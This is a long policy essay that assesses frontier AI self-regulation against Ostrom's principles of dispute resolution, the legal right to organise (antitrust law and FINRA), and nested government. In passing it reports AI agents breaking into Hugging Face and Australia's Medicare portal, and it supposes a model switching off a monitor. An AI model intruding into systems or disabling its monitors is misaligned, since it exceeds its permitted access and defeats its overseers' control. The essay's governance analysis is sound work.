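A judge would have had to decide whether high cyber risk was enough by itself. If it was, and the Midas Project had its facts right, OpenAI broke its own framework. If long-range autonomy was also required, the judge would have had to decide whether the model had it. The system card describes the model as able to take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution", but that doesn't settle whether it has long-range autonomy, because a person can steer it while it works.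 Still, OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that level out, and a judge could fairly have asked whether OpenAI could rule out long-range autonomy.

Courts often read an ambiguous contract against its drafter, which would favour the Midas Project, but a safety framework is not a contract with the public, and OpenAI presumably knows what it meant to write. The timing is harder to defend, because OpenAI published its clarification with the model and nobody could contest that reading before the release. Under Valencia's rules, OpenAI would have had to step aside while others decided the dispute.

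California's frontier AI law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and forbids misleading statements about compliance. Only the attorney general can sue under it, so the Midas Project could publicize its allegation against OpenAI but could not sue. OpenAI maintained that it had complied. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and ten months later no court or regulator is known to have ruled on the allegation. OpenAI's rewriting of the framework may remove the ambiguity without anyone deciding who was right.

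A similar dispute with more at stake arose in July, after the Hugging Face intrusion. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Fortune (2026) that the OpenAI model involved seemed to meet the framework's definition of Critical. The founder of the Midas Project thought "a plain reading" supported him. If they were right, OpenAI needed Critical-level safeguards before it could continue development. Calvin asked whether OpenAI disputed the designation. On 1 September, more than five weeks later, the company announced for the first time that a model had reached Critical. Its critics had no way to force an earlier answer.

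The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a pattern in which commitments give way when they conflict with a model release. The group keeps a public dashboard of policy changes and alleged violations, which is probably the industry's closest equivalent to a court record. But the group also makes the allegations it records, and OpenAI clearly did not accept its finding.

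### When Apollo and OpenAI disagree

Disputes between a developer and an outside assessor are easier to foresee, because the two sides can agree on terms before the work starts. Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, roughly, OpenAI controls the evidence and Apollo controls the conclusions. OpenAI can ask for redactions, and it may also withhold information from Apollo for security reasons, to protect intellectual property, or because sharing it isn't technically feasible, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

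In return, Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential to the pilot. METR has negotiated somewhat different terms.

| Assessment | Who controls the published evidence | What the assessor can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI can have confidential material removed | Explain how the cuts affect its conclusions |
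| METR's early 2026 pilot with four developers | Each company approves any non-public evidence about itself | Write the public report without company editing |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions | Question them in public |

For the pilot, METR also wrote a private report for each company. Its August report on the Hugging Face intrusion states at the top that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. This statement is also useful, because readers who can't see the removed material still learn whether it mattered to METR, which has seen it.

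The rule that OpenAI can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable will be hard to apply. Suppose Apollo wants to publish a transcript in which a model switches off a monitor, and the transcript also reveals how the monitor works. OpenAI would have a good security reason to remove the transcript, but removing it would also spare the company embarrassment. Apollo can tell readers it disagrees, but they can't judge which reason was decisive. Courts deal with similar problems by having a judge read the disputed document in private. A reviewer bound to secrecy could do the same here in a few days.

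The rule on what employees tell Apollo leaves a similar gap, because OpenAI can refuse to confirm a claim that Apollo has no other way to establish. Suppose employees make 100 such claims and half are true. If OpenAI confirms only 25 of the true claims and, rightly, none of the false ones, a third of the 75 unconfirmed claims are true, and readers can't tell which.

Apollo has already used its right to complain. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quoted Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, objecting that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI said Apollo would get models, training records, monitoring information, staff support and computing resources. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can give deep access to a small area.

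OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for oversight and dispute resolution, but they apply only to OpenAI's own assessors, and Apollo's summary of its terms mentions no outsider who could overrule either side. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what the assessors examine. That standard is too strict for trade secrets, which any developer would insist on protecting, but the objection is fairer when applied to OpenAI deciding alone what counts as a trade secret.

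### The dismissed safety researchers

In early October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's main technical contact there. Jasmine Wang managed safety programmes. The newspaper's sources said the dismissals were over confidential information allegedly shared with an outside safety organisation.

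OpenAI said publicly that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. It told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but gave no details. In a statement quoted by the Associated Press (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026), the company denied that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out".

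The three researchers gave their side on 8 October, in an open letter and separate posts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR but had not told him what he had done or when, and had put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He added that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was told he had spoken too much to outside safety groups, and denied leaking any intellectual property. He invited OpenAI to send the three its specific concerns and predicted that it wouldn't, in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

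OpenAI told Jasmine Wang that she had accessed an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her access for recruiting and that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the letter adds that she told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive message. The letter also says that the three researchers coordinated with board members and senior executives when dealing with outsiders.

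Outsiders can't tell who is right. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who commented believed the researchers, though he acknowledges that employers often have legal reasons not to discuss a dismissal. But legal caution about public statements doesn't explain why OpenAI would withhold the details from Korbak himself, if his account is accurate.

Both sides may also be partly right. An employee could share material with METR in good faith, as colleagues had always done, and still break the written policy. The dispute would then be about what the policy meant, like the one over a day's work on the canal. The researchers claimed to have followed "the working norms of the time", and they asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI replied that it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. That was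 easy to say, and clear written rules would be better evidence that the company meant it.

California's frontier AI law protects whistleblowers who work on the gravest risks if they report a serious danger, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company who can act on it. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously and give them monthly updates. Evaluators such as METR are not among the protected recipients, so an employee who tells METR too much may have to rely on the company's goodwill. Dismissed employees can sue over retaliation, but the case can easily take more than a year.

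This matters to people who never worked at OpenAI because assessors depend on employees to tell them where to look, and employees are less likely to do so if they don't know which conversations could get them fired.

### What the available forums cost

The parties mostly argued through the press, which is quick and cheap. But journalists can't order a company to produce its records, and neither side has to accept what they find.

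| Dispute | Forum used | Cost | Speed and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | Press, with a state regulator in the background | Little for either side | OpenAI replied within days, but there is no known ruling after ten months |
| Apollo's access | Press | Apollo risks losing future invitations | Public complaint within three weeks of the announcement, with no neutral decision |
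| Dismissed researchers | Open letter, social media and press | The researchers had already lost their jobs, and OpenAI lost some trust | Both accounts public within about ten days, with no independent finding |
| A farmer's complaint in Valencia | Water court | No lawyers' fees | Decision at the next Thursday sitting |

California's suit against OpenAI shows that courts are available for the worst cases, but they are far too slow and expensive to settle an argument over one sentence in a safety framework.

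### What a minimal tribunal would need

A tribunal needs an agreed text to interpret. Developers have different safety frameworks, but one tribunal could still serve them all, just as one court in Valencia serves canals with different rules. Each developer could file its framework with the tribunal and accept that the version in force on the day of a release governs that release. A company that found its own wording ambiguous could then ask for a ruling before the release instead of publishing its preferred interpretation afterwards.

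The tribunal also needs rules on *standing*, which determine who may bring a case. If only member companies could complain, it might have no cases to hear, since developers have been reluctant to accuse one another. Assessors, employees and outside groups such as the Midas Project should be able to complain too. A short screening stage could remove hopeless cases.

Only some disputes require the judges to see confidential evidence. Staff from rival companies could help decide whether OpenAI's framework required one condition or two, because the framework is public. Whether the model had long-range autonomy depends on internal tests, which only people bound to secrecy and independent of any competitor should see. Finding judges may be harder than writing the rules, because few people outside the companies can assess such tests, and many of those few work for organisations that need the companies'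 invitations.

The tribunal's deadline has to be shorter than the time between new models. OpenAI was using GPT-5.6 models by the summer, so a December ruling on GPT-5.3-Codex would have little practical effect. Two weeks might be enough to interpret a rule's wording, and six weeks to examine evidence. Until the ruling, the developer could follow the stricter reading of the rule. A two-week delay would be annoying but bearable, since OpenAI paused some of its training for that long in August.

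The developers would only have to hand over the evidence, publish the ruling and say what they would do about it, so nobody would need the power to issue fines.

A tribunal could backfire if it led companies to write vaguer frameworks. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of a specific breach only because OpenAI had published fairly specific rules. A company that promised to "take appropriate care" would have been harder to catch. Companies would have less reason to be vague if the tribunal interpreted unclear passages against the company that wrote them. They could still make fewer promises, so the tribunal would work best alongside a minimum standard for what every framework must contain.

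### Verdict on principle 6

Frontier AI self-regulation lacks a quick, cheap and local way to settle disputes. OpenAI has a procedure for disagreements with its assessors, and Apollo and METR can object publicly to what a company removes. But none of the joint arrangements provides a neutral body to decide what a safety framework means or whether a developer followed it. Under the White House Accord, problems go to a committee of the company's board, and the Frontier Model Forum's mandates don't include settling disputes.

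In Cox and colleagues' review, six of the eight communities recorded as lacking this principle failed. The sample is small, and communities in trouble probably have more disputes to settle. Still, this gap should be among the easier ones to close, because developers could start with rulings on public documents, which would reveal no secrets and impose no penalties.

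## Legal permission to self-regulate: antitrust law and the FINRA model

Ostrom's seventh principle is that governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own institutions. For a village, this mostly means that officials leave it alone. In Port Lameron, the Canadian fishery that Ostrom judged fragile, local fishers had settled who could fish where, but federal officials did not recognise their rules.

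Competing companies need more explicit permission, because antitrust law forbids some of the things Ostrom's villagers did. Her two herders saved a meadow by agreeing to graze fewer animals. If two large beef companies agreed to raise fewer cattle, the price of beef would rise and a court could punish them. Developers that agreed to hold back stronger models would also limit what customers can buy, so their right to organise has to include agreeing on limits and punishing a member that breaks them.

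### How Section 1 of the Sherman Act works

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court reads the law as forbidding only unreasonable restraints. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies, explains how courts decide what is unreasonable. In outline, a court takes three steps:

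1. It asks whether the companies made an agreement. A developer that pauses training on its own hasn't made one, even if its rivals happen to pause too.
2. It asks what kind of restraint they agreed on. Price-fixing, dividing up customers and bare limits on output are illegal *per se*, which means that the court won't consider the companies' reasons.
3. It judges most other agreements by the *rule of reason*. The challenger must show harm to competition. The companies can answer with benefits to competition, such as a product that customers trust more. The challenger can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefits.

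Safety is a weak defence for an agreement to limit competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence because it amounted to saying that competition itself was dangerous. The argument for letting AI developers agree to slow down is similar, since it rests on the claim that competition makes them careless. The danger may be far greater in AI, but reducing it still wouldn't count as a benefit to competition.

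Antitrust law complicates conditional cooperation. Ostrom's villagers kept to the rules as long as others did, and they could say so openly. Between competitors, an offer to cooperate if others do can itself be illegal. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of coupon inserts, whose chief executive had told analysts the terms on which the company would end a price war with its only rival. A public offer to delay a model if others do the same is less suspicious because it doesn't concern prices, but a cautious lawyer would still worry about it.

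Customers who win such a case can collect three times their loss, all of it from any one of the companies. If an agreed delay cost customers $1 billion, a single developer could owe $3 billion. Even a 5 percent chance of that has an expected cost of $150 million.

### Group boycotts and Silver's telephone lines

The law also restricts how competitors can jointly punish a company, including through a *group boycott*, which is an agreement not to deal with that company.

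In the 1930s the Fashion Originators' Guild of America, an association of dressmaking firms, tried to stop other manufacturers from copying its members' designs. Members refused to sell to shops that stocked the copies. The Guild inspected shops, audited its members' books, fined members that broke the boycott and ran its own tribunals to decide whether a dress was a copy. It therefore had monitoring, penalties and dispute resolution, which are all part of Ostrom's design principles. The Supreme Court ruled against the Guild in 1941, partly because it was acting like a private government.

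Members of the Frontier Model Forum are also trying to stop others from copying their models. Each member can refuse on its own to sell to a company that distils its models, but a joint refusal would look much like the Fashion Originators' Guild's boycott.

*Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) made fair procedure a condition of a self-regulator's protection from antitrust law. Harold Silver ran two Dallas securities firms that were not members of the exchange but had private telephone lines to member firms. The exchange ordered its members to cut the lines. It gave Silver no warning, refused to tell him why and never let him answer. The Supreme Court held that this would normally be an illegal boycott. Congress had given the exchange a duty to regulate itself, which could have justified the order, but only if the exchange had told Silver the reasons and let him reply.

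Congress has given the Forum no such duty, so it couldn't rely on the same justification. A 1985 case is closer to its position. A buying cooperative of office-supply shops in the north-western United States expelled a member without a hearing. The Supreme Court held that this was not automatically illegal, because the cooperative might have lacked market power and its members might have been able to compete without it.

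Expelling a developer from the Forum is probably lawful today, since the developer could operate much as before. If banks and insurers began to require membership, expulsion would harm the developer more and be harder to defend in court.

### Joint acts in order of risk

Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* says that exchanging technical warnings is fairly safe, but coordinating the pace of development is not. The table rates what developers might do together, based on that distinction and the court cases. The ratings are approximate because courts look closely at the facts of each case.

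| Joint act | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing warnings about jailbreaks, intruders and dangerous abilities | Low | In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat data was unlikely to raise concerns |
| Testing one another's released models | Low | Each developer still decides what to release and when |
| Writing common safety tests | Low to moderate | Industries do this all the time, but a test can shut out a rival |
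| Expelling a member | Moderate | It could be an illegal boycott if companies need membership to compete |
| Refusing chips or cloud services to a careless outsider | High | It is a boycott that could put the outsider out of business |
| Agreeing on a delay or a limit on capability | High | It limits output and could be illegal *per se* |

Common tests can expose the companies that agree on them to antitrust claims. Around 1980, makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used American safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against plastic at its annual meeting. The proposal to allow plastic lost by four votes. A plastic conduit manufacturer sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court let its antitrust claim stand. A standards body for AI would be safer in court if no group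 of competitors could control its votes.

Holland & Knight point out that a court would view a promise to fund safety research jointly, with each company setting its own timetable, very differently from a promise to slow down together. A rule that any model able to break into secure systems must first pass certain tests falls in between, because the delay is a side effect of a safety standard. Pachocki's proposal is closer to a limit on output, since no developer could exceed the agreed capability until it had reached the safety milestone.

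Regulators may also see frequent releases as a sign of healthy competition. In August 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson cited almost weekly model releases as evidence of such competition, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). An agreement that made releases monthly would reduce the release rate he cited.

So the law leaves developers fairly free to exchange information and restricts them most when they try to limit their use of the commons.

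### The waiver dispute of September 2026

Amodei's essay of 12 September, "We Must Pace the Frontier", brought this problem into public view. Its first step, embedded evaluators, needs no agreement between competitors, so Anthropic could take it alone. In the second step, developers in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits. The limits could cover training compute, the nature of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would be "legally challenging", and wrote that the US government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

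Ferguson responded at Georgetown University on 15 September, saying that companies asking for both new regulations and an antitrust exemption were seeking barriers against challengers, and that "everyone should be deeply suspicious". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* noted that he was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic.

On the same day, OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) adds that he cited the airline industry as a precedent.

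Lehane and Amodei could both be right, because they were talking about different things. Existing law allows three companies to discuss testing standards, but they can't safely agree on how much computing power each may use. Amodei's wording added to the confusion, since a waiver for "conversations" would not obviously cover the limits that his second step proposes. The request had apparently grown by early October, when Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

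Smaller competitors objected too. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the laboratories should not get a liability exemption, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. Amodei's request was different, because a company can have permission to talk to its rivals and still be liable for any damage its models cause.

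Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, because incumbents often use safety rules to keep out competitors. But whether a proposed limit is harmful depends more on its terms than on the motives behind it. An agreement that slowed the leaders and left smaller companies free to catch up would be unlikely to protect the leaders from competition.

### What the enforcers have offered instead

Current and former officials have mostly said that existing law is good enough. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argued that genuine collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet with any frontier laboratory that had a concern and pointed to the 2014 statement on cyber threats. The department was considering similar guidance for AI but had apparently published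 none by early December.

A company can also ask the department for a *business review letter*, in which the antitrust division states whether it currently intends to challenge a specific plan. The division relaunched this service on 8 July 2026. On 5 August it withdrew a 1987 letter to Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises investors on how to vote their shares. In *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*, Lent and Schwartz (2026) say the two events show both the value and the limits of such letters. The withdrawn letter had still stood for 39 years, much longer than an AI pause would need. The bigger problem is that a letter doesn't stop customers or state attorneys general from suing, although a court may find the department's view persuasive.

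An exemption passed by Congress would offer firmer protection. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow one for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. By mid-September it was reportedly part of the annual defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still arguing over the bill's contents on 1 December, and Democrats take control of both houses in January. The exemption would help with the Forum's work against distillation, where companies have been unsure what they may tell one another, but it would not protect an agreed delay, which carries the greatest legal risk.

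Antitrust specialists seem comfortable with this cautious approach. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked experts whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection. Most of those it quoted opposed an exemption but saw some use for official guidance. One warned that letting safety justify a loss of competition could lead officials to excuse cartels for many other social goals. These answers are only a rough guide to expert opinion, because they are anonymous and the Chamber is a business lobby.

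OpenAI and Anthropic have been negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Each would get access to the other's models and promise not to keep the other's data. The agreement would turn their 2025 exchange into a lasting obligation at low legal risk, but it would not cover unreleased models.

### How FINRA polices brokers

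The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is an example of how competitors can police one another without breaking antitrust law. This private, non-profit body oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. It took its present form in 2007, but its legal basis dates from 1938, when Congress allowed brokers to set up self-regulatory associations under government supervision.

Federal law requires almost every firm that deals in securities with the public to join FINRA, which examines firms and can fine, suspend or bar them from the business. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million in fines and compensation, a record at the time. FINRA's published guidelines list typical penalties for common offences and recommend heavier ones for repeat offenders, which is close to Ostrom's fifth principle, graduated sanctions. A firm that disputes a charge gets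 a hearing and can appeal within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and finally to a federal court.

The SEC, a government agency, approves FINRA's main rules and can overturn its penalties. This supervision also gives self-regulators much of their protection from antitrust suits. In 1975 the Supreme Court let the New York Stock Exchange fix its members' commissions, which would ordinarily be illegal price-fixing, because Congress had given the SEC power to review them. The exchange lacked this protection when it cut off Silver's telephone lines, because the SEC had no power to review such decisions.

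Supervision also limits FINRA. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily stopped it from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the case. The court thought a private body probably could not put a company out of business on its own authority.

FINRA's oversight does not guarantee good conduct. Bernard Madoff's brokerage was a member, and inspectors from FINRA and its predecessor visited it for years without uncovering his fraud. FINRA said it had no authority over the advisory business where the fraud took place. A body that polices AI could miss a danger in the same way if its inspectors could examine only finished models.

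### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The idea of a FINRA for AI came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. On 14 July 2026, two days before Hugging Face announced that AI agents had attacked it, he proposed an American-led body to test the most powerful models before release. He thought industry should provide most of the money because the body would need skilled staff and a lot of computing power. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing a standards body before Amodei published his essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

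The three companies originally wanted the government involved. According to 李, the White House considered a joint public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang objected. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributes the failure to a lack of support inside the administration, which is consistent with 李's account. An executive order alone could not have exempted the body from the Sherman Act.

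The plan gives the Authority four main jobs:

- supporting outside tests of models before release
- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- turning the developers' existing voluntary promises into specific standards
- deciding who is qualified to audit a model or a laboratory

The second and fourth would fill real gaps. Developers now choose what to disclose about their failures, and they choose their own auditors.

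The founders have not decided whether the Authority should also test models itself. CAISI, the government's testing institute, already does some testing, but some members of the working group doubt it has the resources for all the tests frontier models need.

金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) relays a report that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June, about becoming chief executive. 李 lists Beth Barnes, who founded METR, among the possible scientific advisers, though the group had not contacted everyone on its list. Barnes is well qualified, but METR inspects the same developers, so it could end up seeking approval from a body that its founder advises.

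The comparison with FINRA is weak on the points that matter most:

| | FINRA | Planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory under federal law | Undecided |
| Penalties | Fines, suspensions and bans | Not set out |
| Appeals | Internal appeal, then the SEC and the courts | None described |
| Government supervision | The SEC | None planned |
| Antitrust protection | Substantial where the SEC supervises | None beyond ordinary law |

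A company that disliked a ruling could leave if membership were voluntary. If an Authority imposed serious penalties without supervision, a court might treat it more like the Fashion Originators' Guild than like FINRA. Its legal risk would be lower if it only wrote tests and approved auditors, and let customers, insurers or governments decide what to do with the results.

Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told reporters that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new institution, which may not solve the problem. The Forum's record partly supports this criticism, since three of its four founders now want another body to do what it has not done. A new body with the power to inspect would still be an improvement.

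The companies had announced no launch by early December, as far as is publicly known, so the Authority remains a plan.

### The White House Accord and its first deadlines

The White House Accord is the closest thing developers have to official approval. Its six signatories promised internal controls, outside audits and reviews by their own boards.

On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met the companies to discuss how to carry this out. CNA (2026) reports the deadlines that the White House announced:

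| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed its internal team and hired an outside auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a process for monitoring its models' alignment, so that they do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum standards for its internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of the board committee to review compliance |

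These deadlines make the Accord easier to check. By January, anyone will be able to ask whether Meta has hired an auditor. The last deadline is weaker because the companies will only "aim" to hold the meeting. All four concern what a company does internally, and none sets a date for the common standards that the signatories agreed to work on.

Whether the Accord counts as recognition depends on how much Ostrom's principle requires. She thought even minimal official acceptance could be enough for local fishers to enforce their own rules. A public agreement with the president, followed by meetings with his officials, is surely more than minimal. The agreement makes a federal challenge to the companies' internal controls unlikely.

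But the Accord recognises each company's right to control itself, and says much less about a right to control one another. Friendly officials cannot grant that right either. In the 1930s, American oil companies bought surplus petrol together to raise its price, and later argued that the government had known and approved. The Supreme Court said in 1940 that they would have gained no immunity even if officials had "winked at" the scheme, because Congress had set a procedure for getting approval and the companies had not followed it. AI developers that agreed on a delay at an Accord meeting would likewise gain no immunity from officials' informal approval.

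The Accord doesn't bind the states or private plaintiffs either. California sued OpenAI seven weeks after the company signed.

### Verdict on principle 7

Frontier developers have a partial right to organise. They may write their own rules, share warnings, test one another's models and set common standards, and federal officials have encouraged some of this. But they have no secure right to agree on limits or impose substantial penalties, and no planned body has the supervision that gives FINRA that right.

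Antitrust law is an obstacle to the most ambitious proposals, but it explains little of what self-regulation still lacks. It doesn't stop developers from reporting their own near-misses, asking a neutral panel to interpret their frameworks or applying for a business review letter. Most of the failed communities in Cox and colleagues' review also had the right to organise. If developers want to know whether they may pause together, the quickest way to find out is probably to send the Justice Department a specific draft agreement with an end date and no mention of prices or customers.

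## Layers of government above the firms

Ostrom's eighth principle is that in large systems people make rules, monitor, punish and settle disputes in nested layers, each handling what the layer below it can't.

One of Ostrom's cases was a federation of nine irrigation societies on a river in the northern Philippines. Each society maintains its own canals and shares out its own water, but all nine depend on one dam of bamboo, leaves and sand, which floods can destroy several times a year. No society could keep rebuilding the dam alone, so the federation organises that work.

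### Nesting, overlap and polycentric governance

Layers of government are *nested* when each does a different part of the work, and they *overlap* when several do the same part. For example, if an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers and someone died, the agent's developer might have to report this to California, New York and the European Union, each with its own form and deadline.

Overlap between authorities can be useful. If three authorities each have an independent 30 percent chance of spotting a developer's breach, the chance that at least one does is about 66 percent. But if all three rely on the same report from the developer, they will probably miss the same breaches, and the chance stays close to 30 percent.

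Ostrom called a system with many centres of decision *polycentric*. Her husband Vincent and two colleagues introduced the term in 1961 to describe American cities, where dozens of local governments share one metropolitan area. The centres are formally independent but take account of one another by competing, cooperating or taking their conflicts to a common forum. In her Nobel lecture, Ostrom recalled that small and medium-sized police departments did at least as well as large ones at patrolling, while crime laboratories worked better on a larger scale.

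By the same reasoning, a developer is best placed to examine its own model every day. Only a national government can test whether the model reveals classified knowledge about nuclear weapons, and warning Australia about an accident in California requires an arrangement between countries.

### Who does which job

The table shows what each layer could do in early December 2026.

| Layer | Set rules | Monitor | Punish | Settle disputes |
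|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm | Writes its own safety framework | Tests its models and picks outside assessors | Only itself | Interprets its own framework |
| Frontier Model Forum | Advice only | Passes on members' warnings | No | No |
| US states | Disclosure and incident reporting | Mostly by reading what companies send | Fines, through the courts | Courts |
| US federal government | No general safety law for frontier models | Tests models by agreement | Only under general laws, such as those on deception | Courts |
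| European Union | AI Act, with a voluntary code on how to comply | Can demand documents and test models | Fines, and can require a company to withdraw a model | Courts hear appeals |
| Australia | Planned | Planned | Planned | Not yet specified |
| Paris call | Voluntary promises | Promises of shared test results and alerts | No | No |

Other governments regulate AI in widely different ways. South Korea's basic law on AI is much less strict than the EU's, and Japan relies on voluntary guidance, according to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research group.

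### California, New York and Illinois

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. If an incident puts lives in imminent danger, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. They must also summarize for the office the risks from models they use only internally. These summaries are valuable because an unreleased model took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

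The definition of a critical incident is narrow, however. As passed in 2025, it requires that someone be hurt or killed before it covers stolen or altered model weights or loss of control of a model. It also covers harm from a catastrophe, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A break-in that injures nobody could fall outside the definition.

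New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is a simple form of Ostrom's graduated sanctions. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

Unlike SB 53, Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits, starting in 2028. The quality of an audit depends on the auditor, and two California bills from 2025 proposed ways to oversee auditors. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors with rules on their independence. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the attorney general license private bodies to certify models and given developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits. Neither bill was in force in early December 2026.

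SB 813 was close to Ostrom's nested design because specialists would inspect developers and the state would supervise the specialists. But developers could choose their certifier, so certifiers might compete by being lenient. The attorney general would have to withdraw a few licences before anyone took the supervision seriously.

SB 53 lets California accept an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting in place of its own, so that a company can report once. This kind of mutual adjustment makes a system polycentric, but the federal government has no such rule. In December 2025 President Trump instead ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but it gives companies reason to doubt that their new duties will last.

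### The EU's power to fine

The EU has the most complete set of powers. A company that refuses to sign the EU's code of practice, as Meta did, still has to obey the AI Act. This is a reasonable example of nesting, because the code can deal with technical details while the law is binding.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million. If such a company could earn an extra $50 million by skipping a safety test and had a 50 percent chance of getting caught, a fine would have to exceed $100 million to deter it. The EU's maximum is well above that, but a single violation in California or New York would cost the company far less than it gained.

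The Commission has had this power for only four months and has not yet established how it will use it. The Act also targets models on the European market. Under its code, companies should manage risks before a model reaches that market, but a model that a developer uses only in its American offices is harder for the Commission to regulate. So the Commission, which can impose the heaviest fines, has the least control over the stage at which the Hugging Face attack happened.

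### Australia's plan

Australia is drawing up AI rules because of an accident that originated abroad and did minor direct damage. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurer, in June 2026, and that the government did not learn of it until September.

On 10 November the Australian government announced six duties for any frontier developer that operates in the country. Developers would have to secure their models throughout development, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish a safety framework and keep up with new standards. A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would provide the technical expertise.

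*Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Piper Alderman, notes that the announcement came without a draft bill, a start date, a definition of "frontier AI company" or a figure for the penalties. In July the government expected to put its AI standards before parliament in early 2027, according to Information Age's *govt to introduce ai data centre laws in policy pivot*.

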